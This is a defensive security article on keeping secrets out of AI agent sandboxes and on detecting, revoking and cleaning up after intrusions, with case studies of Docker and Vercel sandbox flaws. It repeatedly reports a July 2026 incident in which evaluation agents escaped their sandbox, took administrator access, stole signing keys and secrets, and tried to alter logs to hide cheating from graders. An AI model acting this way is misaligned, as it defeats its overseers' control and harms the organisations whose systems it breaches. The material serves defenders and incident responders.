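Some cloud services attach a role, a set of permissions, to the sandbox instead of giving it a permanent key. Fisher (2026), in *Popular AI Sandbox Has a Backdoor*, describes research by the security company BeyondTrust on AWS's AgentCore Code Interpreter. The default role in AWS's starter toolkit could read everything in the account's S3 file storage and had unrestricted access to its Secrets Manager, so code in the sandbox could fetch the customer's keys even if the customer had kept them out of it. AWS said this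 was by design. Fisher recommends replacing the default with a role limited to the storage the job needs.

| Delivery method | What code in the sandbox can copy | What a thief can use afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variable or file | The secret | The secret, until someone revokes it |
| Short-lived token | The token | The token, until it expires |
| Attached cloud role | Whatever the role can read | Any lasting secrets among it |
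| Credential broker | Replies from the service | No secret, unless a reply contained one |

### Forty readable credentials become none

If the invented firm moves its 20 model keys and 20 repository tokens to a broker, code in its sandboxes can no longer read any of those 40 credentials, and the 800 copies disappear. Secrets also become easier to replace. In Cloudflare's design, the customer changes a secret once, outside the sandboxes, and every later request uses the new value.

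But an intruder in the sandbox can still send requests through the broker, which adds the token to them. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃*, a Japanese news report on a post by the container company Docker, describes the same limit for SSH keys. Docker's sandboxes let code authenticate through a program on the host so that the agent can push to a repository. Hostile code can use the key this way while the sandbox runs, although it can't copy the key out.

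At the firm, an intruder in one sandbox could use two secrets for at most 30 minutes. Someone with the provider key could use all 40 for as long as the key worked, by sending commands to sandboxes in every project. Revoking the key would end that access unless the intruder had already put malicious code in the sandbox image. The intruder would still have any source code already copied through the broker.

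### Limiting what an intruder can borrow

The customer therefore has to decide which requests should get a secret. An agent that fixes bugs in one repository needs to read that repository and propose changes to it, but it doesn't need to delete it or read the other 19 projects' code. Tuttle gives the example of code that can submit results to one address but can't read anything else from the same API.

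Limiting the agent to certain HTTP methods doesn't work well for Git, which uses POST for both downloading and uploading code. Allowing only GET, which normally reads data, would stop the agent from cloning the repository. The broker has to check the request's path, which names the repository and shows whether Git is downloading or uploading. The path doesn't show which branch an upload will change, so controlling that requires GitHub's own branch rules or a broker that understands Git.

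Limiting which repositories the sandbox can reach also helps prevent code theft. Anthropic warns that an agent can send data to any domain the proxy allows. If the proxy allows all of GitHub, an intruder can use their own GitHub token to upload the firm's private code to their own repository. A broker can prevent this by refusing every path outside the firm's repository and replacing any token the sandbox supplies.

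Rate and spending limits matter most for the model keys, because an intruder's requests to a model look much like an agent's. Anthropic mentions LiteLLM, a gateway that both adds credentials and limits request rates. The limit has to apply to the right thing, though. Suppose each of the firm's jobs normally uses $1 of model time and the broker allows $2 per sandbox. An intruder in one sandbox can then spend $2 at most. Someone with the provider key can start more sandboxes, each with a fresh allowance. If they fill the 600 spare places and replace those sandboxes every 30 minutes for 48 hours, the cost is:

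600 × 96 × $2 = $115,200

A limit on each project works better. Forty jobs an hour cost a project $960 a day, so the firm could set the limit at $1,200. All 20 projects could then spend at most $48,000 in total over 48 hours, against a normal $38,400, so the intruder could add no more than $9,600 to the bill. The intruder could still use up the allowance early each day and leave nothing for real jobs, but most firms would much prefer that to a larger bill, and someone would notice it quickly.

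### Where the broker keeps its secrets

All this assumes that the intruder can't access the broker. That is reasonable for an intruder in one sandbox but may be wrong for someone with the provider key, because several providers offer to run the broker and store its secrets in the same account. At E2B and Daytona, for instance, a key holder may be able to obtain the stored secrets.

Cloudflare's design has a similar weakness. The secrets are in the settings of a Worker, a program that the customer runs on Cloudflare, which also controls the sandboxes. Someone with a token that can replace the Worker's code could presumably install a version that sends the secrets elsewhere. The customer can reduce this risk by giving the orchestrator a token that can't deploy Workers.

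The broker is safer in a separate account, preferably at another company, with credentials the orchestrator doesn't hold. Vercel supports this by forwarding chosen requests to a proxy the customer controls. Each forwarded request includes a token from Vercel identifying the team, project and sandbox it came from. Someone with the provider key could change the network rules to bypass the proxy, but their requests would go out without the secret.

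| Where the firm keeps its 40 secrets | Intruder in one sandbox | Thief with the provider key |
|---|---|---|
| In the sandboxes | Reads 2 | Reads 40 |
| With a broker in the provider account | Uses 2 | Uses 40, and may be able to read them |
| With a broker in a separate account | Uses 2 | Uses 40 |

The broker can do slightly better than the last row if it checks each sandbox's identity against the orchestrator's own list of jobs. It would refuse requests from the thief's 600 extra sandboxes, even though Vercel's token would correctly identify them as the firm's, so the thief would have to use the 400 real ones.

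A separate broker also gives attackers another program to try to exploit. In July, OpenAI's agents first reached the internet through a flaw in a package proxy that their sandbox was allowed to contact (GitLab, 2026). The sandbox must be able to contact a broker too, and the broker also holds secrets.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in virtual machines, and its local version uses a proxy on the developer's computer as the broker. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, a report by Peyton Kennedy published on 30 November 2026, shows that an attacker could get the real keys despite Docker's promise that they would never enter the sandbox.

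The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers often get from third parties. A kit lists the services it needs and the domains that should receive each key. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), Docker asked the developer to approve these domains and saved the answer, but the proxy never checked it. The proxy checked only that the developer had approved a key for that service, then sent the key to whichever domain the current version of the kit specified. A malicious update could therefore redirect a key without prompting the developer again.

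The keys stayed out of the sandbox, as Docker had promised, but the broker sent them to the wrong place. Stronger isolation would not have helped. Neither would the sandbox's network rules, because a malicious kit could also add its own server to the list of permitted destinations.

Docker introduced the flaw in version 0.43.0 on 15 September and fixed it 76 days later, in version 0.55.0 on 30 November. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* that the new version enforces the approved destinations, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth. The new version treats an old approval with no recorded destinations as missing.

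Thirteen services shared the faulty code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic integration, using a dummy key and a server on the same computer. The research covered the local product, and The Hacker News says nobody has established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes ever had the problem.

Kennedy scored the flaw 6.9 and Docker scored it 5.6 on the newest version of CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10. The scores differ partly because Kennedy and Docker disagreed about whether to count harm to the account that a stolen key opens. If a developer's GitHub token can write to every company repository, that harm is most of the damage.

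Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but this is only weak evidence that none happened, because Docker's log recorded a redirected request as an allowed connection without showing that the proxy had added a key. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review their old approvals and replace their keys if they see anything suspicious. PCQuest suggests checking API usage, bills and repository activity, which are better places to look than Docker's log, since the log may look normal.

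### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

In August 2026, Vercel offered $1 million in rewards for breaking its sandbox. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the challenge included defeating the firewall to reach unauthorized destinations or obtain credentials. The firewall was supposed to limit a sandbox to the destinations its customer had approved.

On 12 October, the security startup AIR published a way around that limit. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, explains that the flaw involved how servers check digital certificates. Code in the sandbox could make an approved server contact an unapproved one and pass data to it. The sandbox never connected to the second server, so the firewall detected only permitted traffic.

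The flaw had no fix when Smalley's article appeared on 13 October. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel had asked for time because it didn't yet know how to repair it. He also said the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time. AIR found no evidence that anyone had misused it but couldn't rule that out.

This flaw let data out of the sandbox, whereas Docker's flaw leaked keys that had never been in the sandbox. A repository token kept in a Vercel sandbox could have leaked through AIR's route. If Vercel's firewall had added the token outside the sandbox, code inside would have had no token to send, but it could still have leaked the source code it had downloaded with the token.

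## How is the compromise noticed, and how is access cut off?

Narrow keys and credential brokers reduce what an intruder can take, but the customer still has to notice that someone else is using the account, because the service that issued the key may not notice first. Anthropic, for example, says it "cannot know your key was compromised" and tells customers to revoke an environment key as soon as they suspect a leak. A sandbox provider is presumably in a similar position.

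### What gives an intruder away

The invented firm starts 19,200 sandboxes a day, and each runs code that nobody has seen before. If a monitoring program inspected that code and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sandboxes, staff would get 192 false alarms a day and would soon stop reading them. The orchestrator's requests to the provider are better to monitor because they are more regular.

The most useful check compares the provider's list of sandboxes with the orchestrator's ownership records, which tie each sandbox ID to a job. A sandbox with no record points to a bug or an intruder. Copying the firm's tags onto the sandbox wouldn't hide it from this check, because its ID would still be missing from the records. The firm starts a sandbox every 4.5 seconds, so the two lists will always differ slightly, but raising an alarm only when a mismatch lasts two minutes would avoid most false alarms.

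An intruder could still create and delete a sandbox between two checks. E2B offers a feed of lifecycle events, as well as webhooks that notify the customer's server when a sandbox's state changes. These would reveal the short-lived sandbox, provided the intruder can't use the stolen key to turn them off.

Comparing lists of sandboxes doesn't reveal an intruder who only opens existing ones. E2B can list all snapshots, so if the orchestrator never takes any, finding one may reveal the intruder. The firm can also record which image build each job should use and raise an alarm when a sandbox starts from a different build. If the provider logs the caller's address, a request from an unfamiliar address is a strong sign of theft.

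Outbound traffic is harder to judge. According to OpenAI, the agents' control script on Hugging Face's servers in July fetched new commands every five seconds. At that rate, one compromised server would make 17,280 requests a day. The commands were in a public dataset on Hugging Face itself, so the destination would have looked harmless, but few ordinary programs make requests at such regular intervals.

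SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends watching for machine accounts that behave like a very fast and tireless human. An orchestrator is already fast and tireless, so its owner would do better to watch for changes in its usual sequence of requests.

A decoy key avoids most of these judgements. The firm puts a key that no program uses beside the real ones, gives it no permissions and raises an alarm if anyone tries it. The Stony Brook researchers' decoy keys showed how quickly thieves can try a key they find. OpenAI is adding similar tripwires to its research systems. A decoy only catches someone who finds and tries it, so a thief who got the provider key from an old log might never set off the alarm.

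### Keeping logs outside the account

E2B provides sandbox logs and can export telemetry to other monitoring systems. Modal has a workspace-wide audit log that customers can search for events such as new secrets and download as JSON or CSV. By default, the audit log command returns only the newest 100 events from the past week, and a single request can't cover more than seven days. A customer who first runs it during an emergency may therefore miss the beginning of the intrusion.

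Copies of the logs should be kept outside the provider account because an intruder may be able to delete the originals or stop the export. During the July evaluations, OpenAI's models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors read. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which is a good reason to keep the logs under separate credentials too.

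The program that copies the logs should be able to add entries to the outside store but not change or delete them. It also needs its own credential at the provider, because if it shares the orchestrator's key, revoking that key stops the copying when investigators most need the logs.

According to the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, mostly from logs the agents had left on the Modal workload. A customer can't count on an intruder to leave such a good record.

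Defenders also have to read the logs quickly. In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face describes giving its logs to commercial AI models, which refused to analyze them because they contained real attack commands. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. It now advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident.

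### How the July intrusion came to light

OpenAI had several warnings before its agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory, the package server, as a message board, and agents breaking the rules by accessing the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a search for reachable services across many machines. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

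By then the agents had been administrators of Artifactory for a day. They stayed for another week, until their own traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July. Anyone could see that failure, and an alert the next day, nine days after the intrusion began, led responders to an unauthorized user account and plugins that could run commands.

OpenAI rebuilt the server overnight without the shared credential that the agents had abused. But the incident response leaders still didn't understand why the message board mattered.

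Hugging Face detected the intruder independently. It uses a language model to sort security alerts, and several matching signals exposed the break-in. In its 16 July disclosure, it said that an autonomous agent system was responsible but that it didn't know which model the system used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual identity-related API calls from roles connected with Artifactory. At that point, nobody had reason to link the alert to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders searching files from the account at Organization 1 found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison,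 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked for help revoking the credentials.

Hugging Face had also come across OpenAI's Artifactory hostname and the same Organization 1 account, which made the link much stronger than the two matching credentials alone. Those could have been a coincidence, since other people might have found the same leak. Each company had only part of the evidence, and they connected it only because someone made contact about a routine precaution.

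OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced, which reads its models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is hindsight, because the monitoring wasn't running at the time. The monitoring also wouldn't help much against a human using a stolen provider key, because there would be no model reasoning to read.

### Four ways to cut off access

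People often say they have "revoked access" when they have done only one of four things.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the provider key | New requests with that key | Running sandboxes, other keys, copied secrets |
| Ending sessions and tokens derived from the key | Access the intruder opened with it | Programs already running |
| Stopping running sandboxes | The programs inside them | Use of copied secrets elsewhere |
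| Replacing downstream credentials | Use of the old secrets | Accounts or changes the intruder made with them |

Access derived from another credential is the easiest to overlook. In June, OpenAI's agents turned a shared Artifactory credential into an administrator token and used it to create two administrator accounts. Revoking the original credential wouldn't have removed either account. In July, they stole Artifactory's token-signing key. Anyone with that key can make new tokens, so deleting the old ones achieves little until the owner also replaces the key. By 20 July, the models had created 22 administrator accounts that responders needed to remove.

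Sandbox providers issue derived credentials too. Blaxel's *Delete token for Sandbox Preview* documents separate tokens for previews, and deleting one requires the names of the sandbox, the preview and the token. Alibaba Cloud's *Multi-tenancy management* describes requests that let sandbox tenants create and revoke API keys. A thief with a tenant's key could perhaps create another before the customer revokes the first, so the customer should list every key in the account, not just delete the leaked one.

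### Does revoking the key stop running sandboxes?

Revoking a credential probably doesn't stop sandboxes that are already running. According to Modal, deleting a service user immediately revokes its credentials, so programs can no longer authenticate with them. Modal's guide doesn't mention sandboxes those programs have already started. In *delete service account token*, Ona, a provider of cloud development environments, likewise describes deletion as a way to revoke access and remove compromised tokens. At E2B, killing a sandbox requires a separate request.

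Revoking Anthropic's environment key stops the worker from collecting jobs or returning results, but a shell command already running on the customer's machine will probably keep running. Crabbox users connect directly to their leased machines over SSH, with a separate key for each lease, so someone who has lost access to the coordinator may keep a working connection until the lease ends.

None of these providers promises that revoking a key stops work already running, so a customer should plan for that work to continue. A Modal sandbox can run for 24 hours. If the thief filled the firm's 600 spare sandbox slots just before losing the key, those sandboxes could add another $1,440 to the bill, and the programs in them could attack other people all day.

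To test whether revoking a key also stops the sandboxes it created, customers can start a harmless sandbox that contacts their own server every few seconds, revoke the key and see whether the messages stop. They should also check whether any access token for that sandbox still works. E2B has an option to resume a paused sandbox when it receives a request, so pausing an intruder's sandbox may not keep it stopped.

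### How quickly revocation works

How quickly revocation takes effect depends on whether a service checks the credential on every request or caches an earlier result. Anthropic checks environment keys on every request, so revocation takes effect on the worker's next call. Crabbox caches membership checks for five minutes, which can delay revocation. An operator can extend the cache to an hour or turn it off so that Crabbox checks every request.

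Five minutes is long enough for a thief to copy all 40 of the firm's secrets. Crabbox therefore has an emergency list that blocks listed users immediately. The list accepts only GitHub's permanent numeric IDs. Entering an email address or username instead locks out everyone who logs in through GitHub until somebody corrects the entry. Anyone who may need the list should have users' IDs written down beforehand.

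Customers sometimes delay the cutoff themselves. Modal can give a service user new credentials while the old ones keep working for a chosen grace period, which gives programs time to switch during routine maintenance. After a theft, a one-hour grace period also gives the thief another hour, so the customer should skip the grace period and accept that some jobs will fail.

### When the defender needs the same key

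E2B's *Delete sandbox* shows that a request to kill a sandbox must include a valid API key. If the stolen key is the only one the firm has, revoking it also prevents the orchestrator from shutting down the intruder's sandboxes, but keeping it active lets the intruder start new sandboxes as the firm deletes the old ones.

To cut off the intruder and keep its own API access, the firm can create a second key, keep it away from the orchestrator, and then revoke the first. At most providers this takes a minute or two in the web console, so the firm can do it even when all its software depends on one key. This doesn't work if the intruder also has a console login.

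Some emergency controls can lock out the defender too. A Modal manager can disable every member's API token with one command and enable them again later. The command presumably disables the manager's own token, so the manager would need a browser login to continue. It covers only member tokens, so a thief using a service user's separate credentials might not be affected. An intruder with a manager's token could also run the command against the customer's staff.

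The customer should prepare an emergency credential before anything goes wrong. A separate administrator login protected by a hardware security key is probably the best choice. Nobody should use it for daily work or on a machine that runs agents, and any login with it outside a drill should raise an alarm. The customer should also have a way to reach the provider's security staff. E2B's error messages include one for a banned team, which suggests that E2B can block a whole customer, though it doesn't show what happens to that customer's running sandboxes.

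### An order of action

For the firm with 400 sandboxes, a sensible order would be:

1. Pause the orchestrator's job queue. This needs no access to the provider and stops the firm from starting more sandboxes from an image that may be poisoned.
2. Log in with the emergency credential from a clean computer. Remove unfamiliar logins and keys, and create a new key for the responders.
3. Revoke the stolen key without a grace period, then send one harmless request with it to confirm that the provider refuses it.
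4. End the sessions and tokens that came from the stolen key, including preview tokens and remote connections.
5. Use the new key to block outbound traffic from the running sandboxes. Snapshot any that investigators need, and stop the intruder's without deleting the firm's own work.
6. Disable the 40 downstream credentials at the services that issued them. Create replacements only after dealing with the sandboxes, or the intruder may collect the new secrets as well.
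7. Check the image, give the orchestrator a new key and restart the queue.

A second person should start step 6 as soon as the first begins step 2, because a stolen repository token may do more damage than the provider key. Somebody should also download the logs early, as long as this doesn't delay revocation.

### Acting at once or waiting to observe

Cutting off an intruder immediately stops the firm's jobs and alerts the intruder that somebody has noticed. Investigators may also miss a second way in that they would have found by watching for another day.

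In early July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on the day it found the compromise, but the agents were soon back on the internet by another route. Even so, revoking access and studying the existing evidence for longer before restarting the evaluations would have been safer than waiting and leaving the agents running. Responders had already seen the message board in June, and OpenAI had preserved the server's storage before rebuilding it.

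On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the evaluations at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. During that delay, agents read 956 secrets from its secrets store and gained full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI took time to connect the alert to the evaluations and wasn't deliberately watching the agents, so the incident doesn't show how much harm a carefully planned observation would allow.

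Blocking a sandbox's outbound traffic while leaving it running is often a good middle course. It preserves the intruder's programs and memory for investigators and makes it hard for the intruder to send anything more out. Hugging Face recovered the agents' logs while it was shutting the agents out, which suggests that defenders can learn from an attack while stopping it.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. An hour would be a great improvement on July, but it is still too long to leave a stolen provider key working, so OpenAI should revoke the key first and investigate afterwards.

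## How can cleanup remove the attacker's resources without destroying the wrong ones?

After the invented firm revokes the stolen key, it still has to remove whatever the intruder left in the account. It could delete its own jobs by mistake or leave some of the intruder's programs running. In a bounded cleanup, the firm limits both risks by deciding beforehand which resources the cleanup may touch, who can authorise it and how long it may run.

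### Deleting too much and leaving too much

In October 2025, a routine cleanup at Amazon Web Services deleted a list of server addresses that was in use, with no attacker involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that automated programs publish these lists, called plans, so that customers can reach the DynamoDB database service. One program checked that its plan was newer than the current one, then fell far behind. Meanwhile, a second program published a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first program, relying on its outdated check, then replaced the new plan with its old one. The second program deleted that plan because of its age, even though it was now in use, which removed every address for the service in that region. Customers had trouble connecting for almost three hours, and problems in other AWS services lasted until the next afternoon.

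Intruders can also make it easy to leave some of their resources behind. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes attacks that began on 2 November 2025, in which someone used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency in customers' accounts. The intruder had miners running within ten minutes of getting in. The intruder turned on termination protection for the new machines, a setting meant to prevent accidental deletion, so victims had to turn it off before they could delete them. The intruder also created 14 auto scaling groups, which keep a chosen number of machines running. Each had a target of 20 machines and a maximum of 999. If a victim deleted the machines but not the groups, the groups would presumably have started replacements.

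### Why tags and lists prove nothing

A provider's inventory shows which sandboxes exist, but not which ones the firm wanted, because the orchestrator and the intruder both created theirs with a valid key. Anyone with that key can usually choose names, copy the firm's tags and change expiry labels.

A cleanup program that trusts labels can therefore delete the firm's machines and leave the intruder's running. Crabbox, the tool for leasing remote machines, has a command that removes forgotten machines when there is no coordinator. According to Crabbox's *cleanup*, the command considers only machines with the label `crabbox=true`, then reads their state and expiry time from other labels. It always deletes those labelled failed, released or expired. Someone who could write these labels could mark a working machine as expired and wait for the firm to delete it. They could also protect their own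 machines by leaving off the `crabbox=true` label.

For several providers, Crabbox closes the first of these gaps by also requiring an ownership record that matches the exact machine. The command has a dry-run option that lists what it would delete, and anyone cleaning up after an intrusion should use this first. The command stops at the first deletion that fails, so one machine with termination protection might keep the remaining ones from being deleted.

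### How Crabbox deletes a machine

The coordinator's rules are much stricter. According to Crabbox's *Lifecycle and Cleanup*, the coordinator writes a reservation before it asks a provider for a machine, then adds the identity the provider returns. The finished ownership record ties one exact resource to one lease, and usually to the account and region or project as well. A name alone isn't enough because someone can reuse it. For an Azure machine, Crabbox records both the name and a permanent ID, so a new machine with an old name doesn't match.

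A lease lasts 30 minutes by default. A running command can extend it, normally to at most four hours in total. Crabbox calculates the deadline from the coordinator's own records, so an intruder can't bring it forward by editing a label at the provider. A message from the machine's user can't revive the lease after the deadline.

Before deleting the machine, Crabbox checks its identity again with the provider. For several providers, it also locks the lease's ownership record during this check and keeps it locked until it has deleted the machine and updated the record, so no other Crabbox process can change the record in the meantime. AWS's programs lacked this kind of protection in October, when one published an old plan while another was deleting it.

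A provider may accept a delete request and then fail to carry it out, or carry it out but have its reply get lost. For servers at the hosting company Hetzner, Crabbox records that it is about to send a delete request, then saves the ID that Hetzner gives the operation. It waits for Hetzner to report success and checks that the exact server is gone. If Crabbox crashes after saving the ID, it can resume watching that operation without sending a second request. If a deletion fails when a lease expires, the coordinator tries again five minutes later. Repeating a deletion is safe because Crabbox accepts that the resource may already be gone.

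A resource missing from an incomplete inventory may still exist. AWS returns long lists in pages, and Crabbox rejects the whole list if a later page fails, since the missing machine might be on that page. E2B returns up to 100 sandboxes at a time, so a cleanup program that received only the first six pages of a 1,000-sandbox list might wrongly treat the other 400 as gone. Before closing an old AWS record, Crabbox requires two complete checks at least ten minutes apart.

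If a tag is the only evidence that a machine belongs to Crabbox, Crabbox's coordinator reports the machine but doesn't delete it. An administrator's confirmation can't replace the missing ownership record. Crabbox takes this precaution because an accidental failure can also leave a machine unrecorded. For example, if Daytona creates a sandbox but its reply never reaches the coordinator, Crabbox has no record of the new sandbox's ID. It marks the case as unresolved and doesn't claim a sandbox based on its name alone.

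### Four rules for 1,000 sandboxes

Suppose the firm has paused its job queue and revoked the stolen key. The provider's inventory lists 1,000 sandboxes. The orchestrator has ownership records for 400, and the other 600 belong to the intruder. The intruder has put the firm's tag on 550 of the 600 and labelled 300 of the firm's own sandboxes as expired.

| Rule | Firm's sandboxes destroyed | Intruder's sandboxes left |
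|---|---|---|
| Delete sandboxes labelled as expired | 300 | 600 |
| Delete sandboxes without the firm's tag | 0 | 550 |
| Delete recorded sandboxes after their recorded deadline | 0 | 600 |
| Delete sandboxes without an ownership record | 0, if the records are complete | 0 |

The table assumes that the intruder hasn't labelled any of their own sandboxes as expired or removed the firm's tag from any of its 400 sandboxes. If the intruder had removed those tags, the tag rule too would have destroyed some of the firm's sandboxes.

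Deleting only recorded sandboxes after their recorded deadline protects the firm's work but doesn't remove the intruder's sandboxes. With the queue paused, that rule would delete all 400 recorded sandboxes within half an hour, as planned, and leave only the intruder's.

Crabbox's cleanup rules are meant for bugs and crashes among trusted users, where it makes sense to leave doubtful machines alone. A machine left over from a crash usually costs a little money, while deleting the wrong one can destroy irreplaceable work. Leaving an intruder's machine alone is a much worse choice because it may be attacking other people.

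Cluster API is a Kubernetes project for creating and managing groups of machines. Its *Infrastructure Provider Security Guidance* recommends nearly the opposite default: if a resource created with Cluster API's cloud credentials isn't linked to a cluster after a fixed period, delete it automatically or mark it for later removal. An equivalent rule at the firm would catch all 600 of the intruder's sandboxes, but it would also delete any sandbox whose record the orchestrator had lost and anything a colleague had created by hand with the same key.

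The firm should isolate unrecorded sandboxes first and decide separately whether to delete them. It can block their outbound traffic and close their ports within minutes, and undo both if somebody needs a sandbox back. A second person should then approve a list of exact sandbox IDs for deletion. Approving a description such as "everything without a record" would be riskier, because the set of matching sandboxes could change before the deletion ran.

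Crabbox's forced stop, a recovery command, could support this. It works on one resource at a time and requires the resource's provider and exact ID. For providers that support it, Crabbox inspects the machine and creates an ownership record, then deletes the machine through its normal process. The sweep has no forced version, so removing 600 machines would take 600 separate operations, though a script could run them from the approved list.

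Even the firm's 400 recorded sandboxes may not be safe. A record shows only that the orchestrator created a sandbox, and the intruder may still have accessed it. If the intruder stole the key from the orchestrator's host, they might also have been able to add 600 convincing fake records there. The firm can look for fakes by checking whether each record matches a real job in a separate copy of the queue.

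### Emptying the whole account

A firm that keeps nothing permanent in the account can delete everything there without sorting the attacker's sandboxes from its own. Innovation Sandbox on AWS lends people whole AWS accounts for a limited time, so "sandbox" here means an account rather than a container. Before someone else uses an account, a program called AWS Nuke deletes every resource it supports except a protected set that Innovation Sandbox needs, according to AWS's *Account Cleaner components*.

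One pass often isn't enough, because some resources can't be deleted until others are gone, and deleting a database may create a final snapshot. The cleaner therefore completes three successful passes by default. If the cleanup succeeds, the account becomes available again. If it fails, the account is quarantined so that nobody else receives it, which is sensible when the program can't explain the failure.

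The firm would lose very little by doing the same. Each of its 400 sandboxes has been running for at most half an hour, so emptying the account would destroy at most:

400 sandboxes × 0.5 hours = 200 sandbox-hours of work

If their ages are evenly spread, the loss would be about 100 sandbox-hours. At the example's price of $0.10 an hour, 200 sandbox-hours cost $20. Repeating the jobs could also use up to $400 of model time, assuming $1 per job. The intruder's 600 sandboxes cost $60 an hour, so careful sorting would be cheaper if it took less than about seven hours, counting only sandbox and model bills. That comparison leaves out staff time and any harm the intruder's programs cause in the meantime. Emptying the account also removes the firm's own sandboxes that the intruder may have entered, which careful sorting would leave running.

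Deleting everything is riskier if the account contains something the firm can't recreate, such as a storage volume with the only copy of a week's results. The firm should keep results outside the account and store the instructions for building its image in a separate repository, so that it can build a clean image after the deletion. It should also make jobs safe to repeat, since an interrupted agent may already have opened a pull request.

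Separate accounts reduce the loss further. If each of the firm's 20 projects had its own account and the intruder had reached only one, emptying that account would lose at most ten sandbox-hours of work.

An empty list of sandboxes doesn't prove that the account is empty. AWS's cleaner can delete only the resource types that AWS Nuke supports, and a cleanup program for a sandbox provider may have similar gaps. Somebody should compare the provider's feature list with what the program covers before an incident.

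### What remains after the sandboxes have gone

Deleting every machine in the cryptocurrency mining attack would not have removed everything the intruder created. AWS also found a function that anyone on the internet could run without logging in, and a new user with its own key and full access to Amazon's email service, apparently for phishing.

A sandbox account can contain similar leftovers:

| Leftover | What the intruder could do with it | What the firm should do |
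|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Restart a program or recover copied secrets | Compare all snapshots with the orchestrator's records |
| Image or image tag | Put hostile code in new sandboxes | Rebuild the image and select it by its exact ID |
| Open port or preview link | Return to a running program | Close it and delete its token |
| Stored secret or network rule | Obtain a secret, or send data out again | Replace the secrets and restore saved rules |
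| Webhook or controller | Start new sandboxes automatically | Disable it before deleting any sandboxes |

Snapshots need separate attention because ordinary expiry may not apply to them. Crabbox keeps the snapshots its coordinator manages until someone deletes them, unless the owner has set unused ones to expire. The coordinator doesn't take over snapshots that someone made directly at the provider, even if their names look right. A snapshot can also have several parts, so on AWS, Crabbox records a deletion as complete only after confirming that the machine image and every disk snapshot it owns are gone.

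Crabbox warns that Hetzner and Azure may keep charging for a machine that has been turned off but not deleted. The machine's disk may also still contain the attacker's programs and any secrets they collected.

### What OpenAI removed in July 2026

The agents' return to administrator access on 19 July shows why leftover signing material is dangerous. According to OpenAI, the material they used was in a part of Artifactory's cache that they could read without logging in. They could use it to create new administrator credentials, so they didn't need a program still running from the earlier intrusion.

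The episode shows that a cached file can be as useful to an intruder as a running sandbox, and that a search limited to running programs would not find it. It doesn't show that a cleanup program missed a known leftover. The material probably came from the theft of Artifactory's signing key on 13 July, in which case OpenAI's first cleanup, on 5 July, couldn't have removed it. Nobody at OpenAI had discovered that theft when the agents used the material on 19 July.

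Early on 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed the 22 administrator accounts that its models had created. They also terminated six pods (groups of containers) that the models had started, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that the agents had used to exchange messages. Disabling the repositories cut off the messages without destroying them, and the responders could have restored any repository that turned out to contain something legitimate.

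In addition to using that list, OpenAI erased and reinstalled the worker machines it knew the agents had compromised, and began rebuilding the whole affected cluster, its database and its storage. It also removed Artifactory entirely from the research container system. This was much like emptying an account, though OpenAI had far more to rebuild than the firm would. It was probably the right choice, because agents that had already come back through one forgotten file might have left others.

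### What evidence to keep

An intruder may start cleaning up before the defender does. By 17:11 on 19 July, the pods and storage volumes that agents had created in OpenAI's cluster had been deleted. Responders began stopping the evaluations 26 minutes later. OpenAI's timeline doesn't identify who or what deleted them, but it lists the deletion among the agents' actions.

The defender's own cleanup can destroy evidence too. OpenAI preserved the files in the Organization 1 account when it removed them from public view through a controlled process. Without those files, OpenAI might have taken longer to connect its investigation with Hugging Face's.

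The firm doesn't need to keep all 1,000 sandboxes. It should save the full inventory, including each sandbox's ID, creation time, image, tags, open ports and network rules, because the inventory is small and records what the cleanup removed. It could then snapshot a few of the intruder's sandboxes, choosing ones with different images or unusual traffic, along with some of its own that the intruder seems to have entered. If it plans to empty the account, it has to copy this evidence elsewhere first.

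Only investigators should be able to open the copies, because they may contain hostile programs and will contain working secrets until the firm replaces those secrets. OpenAI took a similar approach to the models themselves, moving the affected versions into restricted storage and removing the available copies from their original locations.

### Limits on speed, time and authority

Limiting how fast a program can delete resources keeps it from applying a wrong decision to everything at once, which gives people time to notice the mistake. Cluster API recommends limiting how fast software can create, change or delete cloud resources. After the October outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity one of its load balancers could remove when automated health checks failed.

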